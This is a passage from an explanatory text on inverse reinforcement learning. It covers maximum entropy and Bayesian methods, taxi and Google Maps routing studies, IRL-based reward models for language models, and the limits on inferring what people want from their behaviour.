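Matching averages also does not determine how the learner behaves. Suppose route A takes 20 minutes with 6 turns, route B takes 26 minutes with 1 turn, and a driver takes A in 3 trips out of 10 and B in the other 7. The driver averages 24.2 minutes and 2.5 turns. If a third route, C, takes 23.6 minutes with 3 turns, a learner could match these averages exactly without ever taking A, by taking C in three trips out of four and B in the rest.

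### Maximum entropy

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) resolved this by choosing the most even distribution over paths that matches the averages. Any other matching distribution would favour some paths on grounds other than their features. They measured evenness by the *entropy*, −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), where the sum runs over all paths ζ.

Let f(ζ) be the feature totals of a path, such as its minutes and turns, and let f̃ be the averages in the demonstrations. We maximise the entropy subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Using Lagrange multipliers θ for the first constraint and ν for the second, we set the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

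−ln P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + ν = 0

Solving for P(ζ), and choosing ν so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ))

This is the logit choice model with whole paths as the options. The multipliers θ are the reward weights, and they absorb the rationality coefficient β. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e times as likely.

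To find θ, we maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations. The average log-likelihood per path is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), which is just the average of f(ζ) under the model. The gradient is therefore

∇L = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or observed features minus expected features. If the model's trips contain more turns than the driver's, we lower the weight on turns. With deterministic dynamics the likelihood has no false peaks, so small steps of this kind lead to the best fit. There the averages match, which means that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also holds.

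We still need the expected features, and we can't list billions of paths to get them. Ziebart and colleagues compute them in two sweeps. The first works backwards from the destination and gives each road segment a number Z(s), the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways to finish the trip from there. The probability that the driver takes a particular exit from the segment is that exit's share of the sum. The second sweep works forwards from the start, multiplying these probabilities to find how often the driver is expected to use each segment. Multiplying each segment's features by that frequency and adding the results gives the expected features.

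### Two pairs of routes, worked through

We can fit this model by hand to the driver who takes A in 3 trips out of 10. Let m be the weight on a minute and t the weight on a turn. Route A is 6 minutes shorter than B and has 5 more turns, so

−6m + 5t = ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85

One equation can't determine two weights. The observed choices fit equally well if a minute is worth −0.1 and a turn −0.29, if a minute is worth −1 and a turn −1.37, or if a minute is worth +0.08 and a turn −0.07. The last pair would mean that the driver enjoys long trips.

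The gradient method would reach this last answer if it started with both weights at zero. The model would then take A half the time and average 23 minutes and 3.5 turns. The driver averages 24.2 minutes and 2.5 turns, so the gradient is +1.2 for minutes and −1.0 for turns. The first step would therefore give minutes a positive weight, which treats extra minutes as desirable.

A second pair of routes resolves the problem. Both have the same number of turns, but one takes 20 minutes and the other 25, and the driver takes the faster one 8 times out of 10:

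−5m = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39

This gives m = −0.28, and substituting it into the first equation gives t = −0.50. The driver therefore dislikes one turn as much as 1.8 extra minutes of driving. We can now predict choices on roads the driver has never used. For example, the driver should choose a 30-minute route with no turns over a 24-minute route with four turns about 59% of the time.

If we assumed instead that every trip was optimal, we would learn nothing from these 20 trips. The driver took each of the four routes at least once, so the two routes in each pair would have to be equally good. A tie in the second pair means that the driver doesn't mind extra minutes, and a tie in the first then means that the driver doesn't mind turns either.

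### A distribution over rewards

With only twenty trips, the estimate is uncertain. A turn would have counted as 2.2 minutes if the driver had taken the faster road 7 times instead of 8, and as 1.6 minutes if the driver had taken it 9 times. The Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir represents this uncertainty, which a single estimate doesn't show.

For example, if the weight on a minute stays at −0.28, a driver who counts a turn as 1, 2 or 3 minutes would choose A over B 57%, 25% or 8% of the time, respectively. If these three values start out equally likely, their probabilities become 18%, 73% and 9% after the ten trips in which the driver took A three times.

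Real problems have too many possible reward functions to check individually, so researchers sample them. In Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's version, the computer proposes a random reward function and a random value of β, solves the planning problem for them, and calculates how probable the demonstrations would be. If the demonstrations are more probable than under the current reward function, it moves to the new one. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the new probability divided by the current one. Over many rounds, the reward functions it visits approximate the posterior distribution.

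The drawback is that each proposal requires solving a new planning problem. The result can also depend on the starting reward function. When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tried Ramachandran and Amir's original method, it only slightly improved whatever reward function they started with. With their own version, they accurately recovered the preferences of simulated people who acted imperfectly. They could then compute policies that served those preferences better than the people's own behaviour had, which simply copying that behaviour can't do.

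Bayesian IRL usually applies the logit formula to each action, assuming that the person will act optimally afterwards. Ziebart and colleagues object to this with an example of three equally good routes to the same place. One branches off at the first junction, and the other two share a road before splitting later. The action-by-action model gives the first route a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, and it can give different probabilities for the return trip. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third.

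Equal shares aren't always more realistic, though. If the two roads that split later differ only by a detour around one block, most people would think of them as the same road, and 50% for the first road is the better prediction. The logit model had the same weakness when we added a near copy of a flight.

### The same problem in econometrics

John Rust developed a similar model in 1987 by studying when the head of maintenance at a bus company replaced engines. A new engine costs a lot now but saves on repairs later, so a model that treated each choice in isolation would make replacement look like a preference for spending money. For each guess at the costs, Rust solved the manager's planning problem and calculated how probable the recorded replacements would be, then adjusted the guess to raise that probability. Economists call this approach *dynamic discrete choice*.

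Rust used Gumbel draws for the manager's unseen reasons, as in the random utility model. If these average zero and β is 1, the value of a state is

V(s) = ln Σ exp(r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′))

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a, the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, V(s) is the logarithm of Z(s), the number that Ziebart and colleagues compute in their backward sweep.

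Rust's version also explains why a driver might prefer the stretch of road that splits later. The driver doesn't yet know which branch will look better when they reach the split, so having two to choose from has some value. Valuing the choice this way makes sense if the branches are really different, but is a mistake if they are almost the same.

The two models differ when the dynamics are random. The 2008 formula from Ziebart and colleagues multiplies the probability of each path by the probability of its chance events. They offered it as an approximation for cases where chance has little effect on behaviour. Suppose a traveller can take a safe connection, with a reward of 0, or a tight one that is equally likely to bring +5 or −5. Both have an average reward of 0, so in Rust's model the traveller takes each half the time. Under the 2008 formula, the traveller takes the tight connection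 99% of the time, because exp(5) is so much larger than exp(0) that the lucky outcome dominates the sum.

In 2010 Ziebart and others published a corrected version, *maximum causal entropy*, in which each choice depends only on what the person knows at the time. It leads to Rust's equation. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL.

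*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the problem to the engineer Rudolf Kálmán, who worked on it in 1964 as "inverse optimal control", before either field had its own version. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, applied discrete choice to chatbots, with the prompt as the state and the response as the chosen option. They note that the model assumes we know every option the person could have chosen. This assumption is doubtful for a driver who may not know all the roads, and more so for someone writing a paragraph.

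### From taxis to Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum entropy IRL on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They collected GPS data for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided it into about 13,000 trips. After removing trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403 trips. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described with 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn.

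Given the start and end of a trip, each model had to predict the route:

| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-by-action logit | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights that make the driver's route clearly better than the alternatives, without assigning probabilities. It does badly when no such weights exist, as with our driver who switches between routes. Maximum entropy performed best, but in the last column the action-by-action model achieved about three quarters of the same improvement over the fastest route.

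In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues also used taxi data to infer where a driver was going from the first part of a trip. They could do this because the model gives a probability for each route to each destination.

The Google Maps study used a network of 200 million road segments, which gave the researchers a practical reason to learn a reward function instead of a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy needs a separate set of instructions for each of the 200 million possible destinations. A reward function needs only a number for each road segment or turn. Google can compute these numbers in advance, and an ordinary route-finding program can add them up for any trip.

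Maximum entropy IRL was slow to train and became unstable when the costs of driving came close to zero. The sum over paths includes drivers who go round in circles, and if the cost of circling is too low, the sum becomes infinite. The researchers let the model driver weigh all possible routes for the first H steps and then take the best route from there to the destination. With no limit on H, this is maximum entropy IRL. With H = 1 it is the action-by-action model, and with H = 0 it is essentially maximum margin planning. The best results came at H = 10, which also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. The researchers suggest that people may plan this way too, considering many options nearby and approximating the rest.

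The study counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route. In nine test cities, the results for driving were:

| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| IRL with weights on road features | 45.5% |
| IRL with a neural network and a separate number for every segment | 50.3% |

Worldwide, the full model raised exact matches from 42.8% to 49.6%. The "16 to 24%" improvement is relative to the older system, and the 24% figure is for scooters and other two-wheelers in the test cities.

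The choice of IRL algorithm mattered less than how detailed the reward function was. With the most detailed reward function, the action-by-action model matched 49.9% of car trips and maximum entropy matched 50.1%. For two-wheelers, the action-by-action model did slightly better, at 55.5% against 54.9%. So the advantage that Ziebart and colleagues found for maximum entropy doesn't seem to be general.

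Learning a separate reward for every road segment predicts routes well, but those rewards may not be preferences. In Nottingham, Google's map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment. This corrected the map's error, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates. The trips also came from people who were using Google's navigation at the time, so the model may have learned partly from their habit of following directions.

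### Learning from written demonstrations

Language models can learn from demonstrations too. A demonstration here is a prompt with a good response, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. The usual method, *supervised fine-tuning*, trains the model to make the demonstrated tokens more probable. This copies the demonstrations without producing a reward function. Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using a reward model fitted to people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Several groups have used IRL to get a reward model without those judgements.

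IRL could improve on copying demonstrations because a copying model's mistakes accumulate. After writing one odd sentence, the model has to continue from text unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, cite theoretical results in which the loss from copying can grow with the square of the text's length. With a reward model, the language model can practise on its own output and learn from its mistakes.

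Zeng and colleagues look for the reward function whose best policy makes the demonstrations most probable. They define the best policy as the one that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. It has the same exponential form as before:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y))

where x is the prompt, y the response and π_ref the reference model. The gradient is again observed minus expected, except that the expected part now comes from responses that the model writes. Training alternates between two steps. First, reinforcement learning improves the language model under the current reward. Then the researchers pair each demonstration with one of the model's own responses, and train the reward model to score the demonstration higher.

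In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise posts from 10,000 example summaries written by a model with 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24% of the time after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 33% of the time after IRL. However, the large model had been trained on human comparisons, so its examples already reflected human judgements.

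In the second experiment, they started from a fine-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and used a public set of conversations. They compared IRL with SPIN, a method that also pairs demonstrations with the model's own responses but has no separate reward model:

| | Starting model | SPIN, round 1 | SPIN, round 2 | IRL, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation score (MT-Bench) | 5.37 | 6.16 | 3.29 | 6.60 |
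| Accuracy as a judge of responses (RewardBench) | 55.9% | 43.8% | 38.9% | 69.8% |

The conversation scores suggest that a separate reward model made training more stable. The learned reward was much more accurate overall, but its accuracy on safety questions fell from 62% to 49%, possibly because ordinary conversations contain few examples of what to refuse.

A reward model of this kind is a large neural network, so it is hard to see what it rewards. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, restricted the reward to eight named features of a response. These were helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the response's length, and how much of it was about each of several topics. Their method, PARED, fits a logistic model that uses these features to estimate the probability that a response is a demonstration rather than the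 language model's own work. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. As the language model improves, PARED keeps refitting the logistic model to the language model's latest responses.

They used 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, to train a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Another language model then compared the results with the original Qwen:

| Training | Win rate against the original |
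|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimisation trains the model to prefer each demonstration to one of its own earlier responses, without a separate reward. PARED worked best when combined with fine-tuning on the demonstrations, and did worse than fine-tuning when used alone. With only 500 demonstrations, though, PARED alone won 64.6% of comparisons, while fine-tuning won 57.9%.

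Comparing PARED with the two raw scores helps test whether demonstrations contain anything more than "be helpful and harmless". For Qwen they seemed to, since rewarding the scores directly made the fine-tuned model worse. But with a Gemma model the raw scores did better than PARED, at 75.9% to 61.8%, so the result may depend on the model.

Named features helped the researchers find a fault. When they fitted the reward once and then froze it, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate was only 58.1%. The coefficients on length were positive, so the reward tended to increase with length, and the model learned to write more. Refitting the reward during training kept responses near 648 tokens. When the researchers left length out of the features, the frozen reward did almost as well as the refitted one, at 83.7% and 84.6%.

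Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment. The results show that IRL can extract more from good examples than copying alone can, but Wiliński and colleagues did not test human-written examples, which would be less uniform.

Both methods give a single score to a finished response, so they treat writing as one choice among all possible texts. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, argue that this is not enough for mathematical reasoning, where training must identify which steps were good. They learn a reward for each token from expert solutions and from checks on whether the model's final answers are correct. Calculating Z exactly would mean summing over every possible text, so they estimate it by sampling solutions from the model they are training, giving more weight to those with a high reward that the model was unlikely to write.

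Wu and colleagues also argue that the reward function is useful even when copying works well, because developers can add to it. If the expert solutions are correct but long-winded, a developer can add a length penalty to the learned reward and train a model that reasons more briefly than the experts did.

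## What the behaviour leaves undetermined

Twenty trips left the driver's weights uncertain. More trips would make the estimate more precise, but some uncertainty would remain no matter how many we recorded. Even if we knew the dynamics, had the correct behavioural model, and had unlimited data showing exactly how often the person takes each action in each state, many different reward functions would still produce those frequencies. This is harmless if we only want to predict the same person in the same surroundings, but it can cause serious errors once the surroundings change.

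### Changes to the reward that don't affect behaviour

Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change what the person chooses, because they get the extra amount whatever they do. This assumes they can't affect how long the rewards continue. If a driver's rewards stop on arrival, for example, a bonus for every minute on the road makes longer trips more attractive.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the units. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this to counting in cents instead of dollars. As with the flight bookings, we can determine the scale only if we know β. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that assuming the wrong β only rescales the inferred reward.

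A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. We assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. This works like a loan. If a state has a potential of 10, the person receives an extra 10γ on entering it and pays back 10 on leaving. The repayment comes one step later, so from the moment of entry it is also worth 10γ, and the two cancel. Over a whole trajectory, the only amount left is the repayment for the starting state, which no action can change.

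We also learn nothing about rewards for things that can't happen. If drivers can't reach a street, any reward for being there fits the data. And if an action has several possible outcomes, only its average reward affects behaviour, so we can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another and still fit the data, as long as the average stays the same.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much remains open by counting. Suppose a map has 20 junctions with three exits each, and each exit has its own reward, which makes 60 unknown numbers. The frequencies at each junction add up to 1, so we observe only two independent numbers per junction, or 40 in total. That leaves 20 numbers undetermined, one for each junction. In Rust's version of the logit model, we can choose any value V(s) for each state, and the reward function

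R(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

will produce exactly the observed policy π. The difficulty is that we observe only the combined effect of what an exit offers now and what it leads to. A driver may take a road because it is pleasant or because of where it goes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions. With a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, potential shaping and changes where the person never goes are the only sources of ambiguity.

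### Going round in circles

Suppose a one-way path leads from a start through a middle to a goal. Each morning a person either walks it or stays at home, and they usually walk. They earn 10 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, and we ignore discounting. The table compares this true reward with two others that fit the person's behaviour equally well:

| Move | True reward | Reward for reaching the middle | True reward with a potential of 10 on the middle |
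|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle to goal | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle back to start (impossible so far) | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In every column the walk earns 10 in total and staying at home earns nothing, so all three predict the same behaviour.

Suppose someone now opens a path from the middle back to the start, and we let a robot plan its own route using the reward we inferred. The robot walks to the goal if we inferred the true reward, but if we inferred the reward for reaching the middle, it earns 10 on every lap and so circles for ever. This also happens with discounting. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the equivalent reward for reaching the middle is 9, so circling for ever is worth about 47 and walking to the goal only 9.

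The third column shows that potential shaping doesn't cause the problem. Full shaping subtracts 10 for leaving the middle in either direction, so a lap earns nothing. But nobody could walk back while we were collecting data, so the data don't restrict the reward for walking back. An algorithm that attaches rewards to places would set that reward to 0. Preferring simple reward functions wouldn't help either, because a reward of 10 for reaching the middle is just as simple as a reward of 10 for reaching the goal.

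### The same environment and a new one

Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of failure can't happen if we use the reward in the environment where we learned it. In both the action-by-action logit model and maximum causal entropy, the reward functions that fit the person's policy differ only by potential shaping and by changes that leave every action's average reward the same. These reward functions therefore rank all policies identically in that environment.

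We learn less about the preferences of someone who always acts optimally than of someone who sometimes picks a worse option. If a client always books flight A when B and C are also available, we can't tell which of the other two they would prefer if A sold out. A client who follows a logit model, choosing better options more often but not always, would sometimes book B or C, and the proportions would show which they like more. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour can leave the ranking of the other policies undetermined in every environment except those with a single state and two actions.

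Their results for new environments are much more pessimistic. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, which includes functions with exactly opposite rankings. If the dynamics change even slightly, in even one state, some reward functions that fitted the old behaviour are a distance of 1 apart in the new environment.

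They illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and it slips in the same way in other directions. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, and another gives −1 for moving straight right but 2 for moving diagonally right. Both give the opposite amounts for moves to the left, and nothing for moving straight up or down. Trying to go right has an average reward of 1 under both, so they produce the same behaviour. If the grid stops being slippery, the robot always moves straight, and the second function now rewards going left instead of right.

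Changing the discount factor can have a similar effect. For someone with γ = 0.9, receiving 900 now and paying 1,000 one step later are together worth nothing, so their behaviour can't show whether their rewards include such a loan. A planner with γ = 0.95 would count it as a loss of 50. If the loan were large enough, this loss would outweigh everything the person cares about.

These theorems concern the worst case. Few people would enjoy moving diagonally while disliking moving straight, so a sensible prior would give that reward function little weight, but the data alone can't exclude it. The circling example is more worrying in practice because neither of its reward functions looks strange.

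### Rewards recovered from language models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) looked for this ambiguity in a setting where they knew the true reward. They trained language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then used IRL to infer a reward function from what the models wrote.

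The researchers ran IRL on the smaller model for 60 rounds and kept the reward model from each round. Eight of these reward models distinguished toxic from non-toxic text about equally well, with F1 scores above 0.80. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of target items that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.) But they assigned quite different rewards. Some gave large positive rewards to non-toxic text, while others mainly gave large negative rewards to toxic text.

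Some of this variation is harmless. If the model chooses one response to each prompt, adding the same number to the reward for every response to that prompt changes nothing, so a positive reward for a toxic response doesn't mean the reward function favours it. Differences in reward between responses do matter, because they determine how much relevance or fluency a model would give up to avoid toxicity. The 60 reward models also came from successive stages of one training run, so some of the differences between them may reflect unfinished training rather than ambiguity that would remain even with unlimited data.

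Joselowitz and colleagues suggest limiting the range of rewards to reduce the ambiguity. This would make the reward models easier to compare, but it wouldn't show which one is right. They also see the variety as useful, because a developer can choose the reward model that suits the task or average several.

### Watching the same person in different environments

We could avoid the circling error by watching the person after the path back opens. They would still walk on from the middle to the goal, whereas someone rewarded for reaching the middle would turn back and circle.

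Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the person's rewards depend only on the state and the action. We observe the person under two sets of dynamics, or observe two people who share these rewards but discount the future differently. If the two cases are different enough, we can recover the rewards up to a constant. For the map with 20 junctions, each case gives formulas for the 60 rewards in terms of 20 unknown values. The rewards are the same in both cases, so setting the formulas equal gives 60 equations in 40 unknowns.

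*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition, which is that 39 of these equations must be independent, leaving only the constant unknown. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments can fail to identify the true reward if shaping it with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same false reward.

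Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated frequencies can cause large errors in the inferred reward. The method also assumes that the person wants the same things in both environments. A traveller who values time more on business trips than on holiday would violate this assumption, and the equations might then have no solution.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. With one step left, the only later reward the person has to consider is a final payoff, which we assume we know. With two steps left, they also consider where the first step leads. Cao and colleagues prove that watching behaviour change as the deadline approaches can identify the reward up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

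Amin and Singh let the observer design the environments in which a person acts. In one of their mazes, the person always takes the shortest path to a place x, which passes through a place y. The person may care only about x, or may like y as well. The observer can move the walls to distinguish these explanations and to learn how much further the person will walk for x than for y.

If the observer can freely set where each action leads and with what probability, a few experiments are enough to measure the reward of every place. The first experiments find the best and worst places by letting the person choose between pairs, which halves the number of candidates each time. Later experiments let the person either stay in a place or gamble between the best and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the person is nearly indifferent, and those odds give the place's reward on a scale from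 0 to 1. Each experiment can test many places at once, so measuring 100 places to within 0.01 would take about 21 experiments. But the observer must see what the person would do in every place, and Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has such complete control over another person's surroundings.

Amin and Singh also simulated the more realistic case in which the observer can only move walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They tried more than a thousand ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best misjudged at least one square by more than 5 on average.

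### Choosing where to watch

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who has a fixed list of environments and can choose where to request each demonstration. This makes sense when changing the environment is easier than getting a demonstration, as when a robotics lab moves objects around for a skilled operator. The goal is to infer a reward function that works well in every environment on the list. The measure of success is its shortfall, which is how much worse a policy based on it does than the expert's own policy in the environment where that difference is largest.

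Their method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the observer cycles through the environments and requests demonstrations in each.
2. After that, the observer estimates the reward from all the demonstrations so far, goes to the environment with the largest information gain, and repeats.

Villin and colleagues calculate the information gain from how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to small changes in the reward. An environment scores highly if behaviour there is sensitive to changes that would hardly have affected the earlier demonstrations. This sensitivity depends on the unknown reward, so the observer needs the warm-up to get a reasonable first estimate of it.

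Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal. A longer list of environments lengthens the warm-up but doesn't itself affect the rate. In an environment that isn't on the list, some error may remain however many demonstrations there are, because some aspects of the reward that matter there may not affect behaviour in any listed environment.

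The experiments used sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. Choosing by information gain without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. The version with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up, so the fivefold reduction comes from a version that the theorem doesn't cover. The observer often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the other squares were equally rewarding.

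In another test, they used small random environments and measured the shortfall in 1,000 new ones after 100 demonstrations. The training environments differed from one another either to a similar degree or very unevenly. Lower numbers are better:

| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then information gain | 2.93 | 13.63 |
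| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Seeing several environments helped most when they differed to a similar degree, and in that case choosing carefully among them added little. When the differences were uneven, choosing by information gain helped much more. IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the expert, even though the usual argument for inferring a reward is that it transfers better than copied behaviour.

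The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows β. If the expert departs from the assumed behavioural model, the shortfall grows in proportion to how far the expert's behaviour is from optimal under that model. Villin and colleagues used simulated experts, which followed the model exactly.

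## Choosing a model of how people err

People, unlike simulated experts, don't follow a behavioural model exactly, and an observer with the wrong model can draw a wrong conclusion from accurate data. When the client in the flight example booked the faster flight, the assistant raised the probability that an hour is worth $50 to them from 50% to 79%. That calculation assumed β = 1. With β = 0.2, a client who values an hour at $50 would book the faster flight 60% of the time, and one who values it at $10 would book it 44% of the time. The same booking would then raise the probability to only 58%.

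β describes how often people err, but not in which direction. The logit model treats errors as random, so they should roughly cancel out over many choices. Someone who always underestimates how tiring a layover will be makes the same error every time, and a logit model will eventually mistake it for a preference.

### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine both what a person wants and how they err. They call the link from preferences to behaviour a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). They suppose that the observer knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. The task is to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R)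 = π.

Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because we can combine it with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns π. These four pairs all fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | What the person is like |
|---|---|---|
| p, a realistic mixture of sense and bias | R | Wants R and pursues it imperfectly |
| −p, which treats every reward function as p would treat its negative | −R | Wants the opposite and pursues it perversely |
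| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs |
| Ignore rewards and follow π | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |

The logit model has its own version of the second row. Its probabilities depend only on β multiplied by utility, so a client with β = 1 and a utility of −p − wh books each flight with the same probability as a client with β = −1 and a utility of p + wh. The second client likes high fares and long flights, but usually picks the option they like less. An assistant that believed this explanation would book the slowest and most expensive flight. The bookings can't rule it out, so we require β to be positive.

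Watching the person in more environments, which reduced the ambiguity under a correct model, doesn't help here, because π already covers every situation.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Running any planner in the table on its reward function gives π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The last two pairs need only π and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as possible. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes just two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward function from its negative either.

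### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that no method can reliably find what a person wants from only the person's policy and a bias towards short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does, its shortfall in reward will be at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

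The theorem doesn't affect a system that only predicts what the person will do, since all the pairs make the same prediction. The theorem also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" one, in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. Only someone who already knew the right answer could design a language to give it the shortest program.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the realistic pair is more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to include many details of human bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also note that people disagree about which choices are irrational. If this argument is wrong, simplicity might exclude the last two rows of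 the table, but R and −R would still be tied.

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest from data. One example is requiring β to be positive, which means assuming that people pick what they like more often than what they don't.

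We can also assume that people are nearly rational in some situations, and use those situations to measure their errors. Suppose the client sometimes sees the same flight at $300 on one website and $500 on another, and buys the cheaper ticket 88% of the time. If we assume they would rather keep the $200, these choices give β = 1. We can then use that value where we don't know what they want. But people probably make fewer mistakes when comparing identical flights than when weighing money against time.

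Another option is to look at how the person decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player has a hand that loses only if the opponent holds two particular cards. The opponent is betting confidently, and the player calls. The player may want the money and have judged from the cards that they will probably win. Or the player may want to flatter the opponent by losing, and have judged from the opponent's confidence that they will probably lose. Both explanations fit the call, although their reward functions are exact opposites. We could tell which is right if we knew which evidence the player used, provided we interpreted their thinking correctly.

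### Choices depend on beliefs

The two poker players want opposite things but make the same choice because they hold different beliefs about the cards. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has raised the general objection to revealed preference that a choice reveals a preference only if we also know what the person believed about the options. *Data for IRL*, a forum post about learning human values, gives the example of someone who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. An observer who assumes they know about the shortcut may infer that they enjoy something along the way.

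In the flight example, booking the slower flight, A, lowered the probability that the client values an hour at $50 from 50% to 13%, but that assumes they knew B takes 12 hours. If they misread the time zones and thought B took 18 hours, someone who values an hour at $50 would book A 73% of the time, and someone who values it at $10 would do so 86% of the time. With this false belief, the booking lowers the probability only to 46%, so we learn very little from it.

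Hausman's objection means that beliefs are another unknown to infer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to simultaneously infer preferences, false beliefs and a tendency to give in to temptation.

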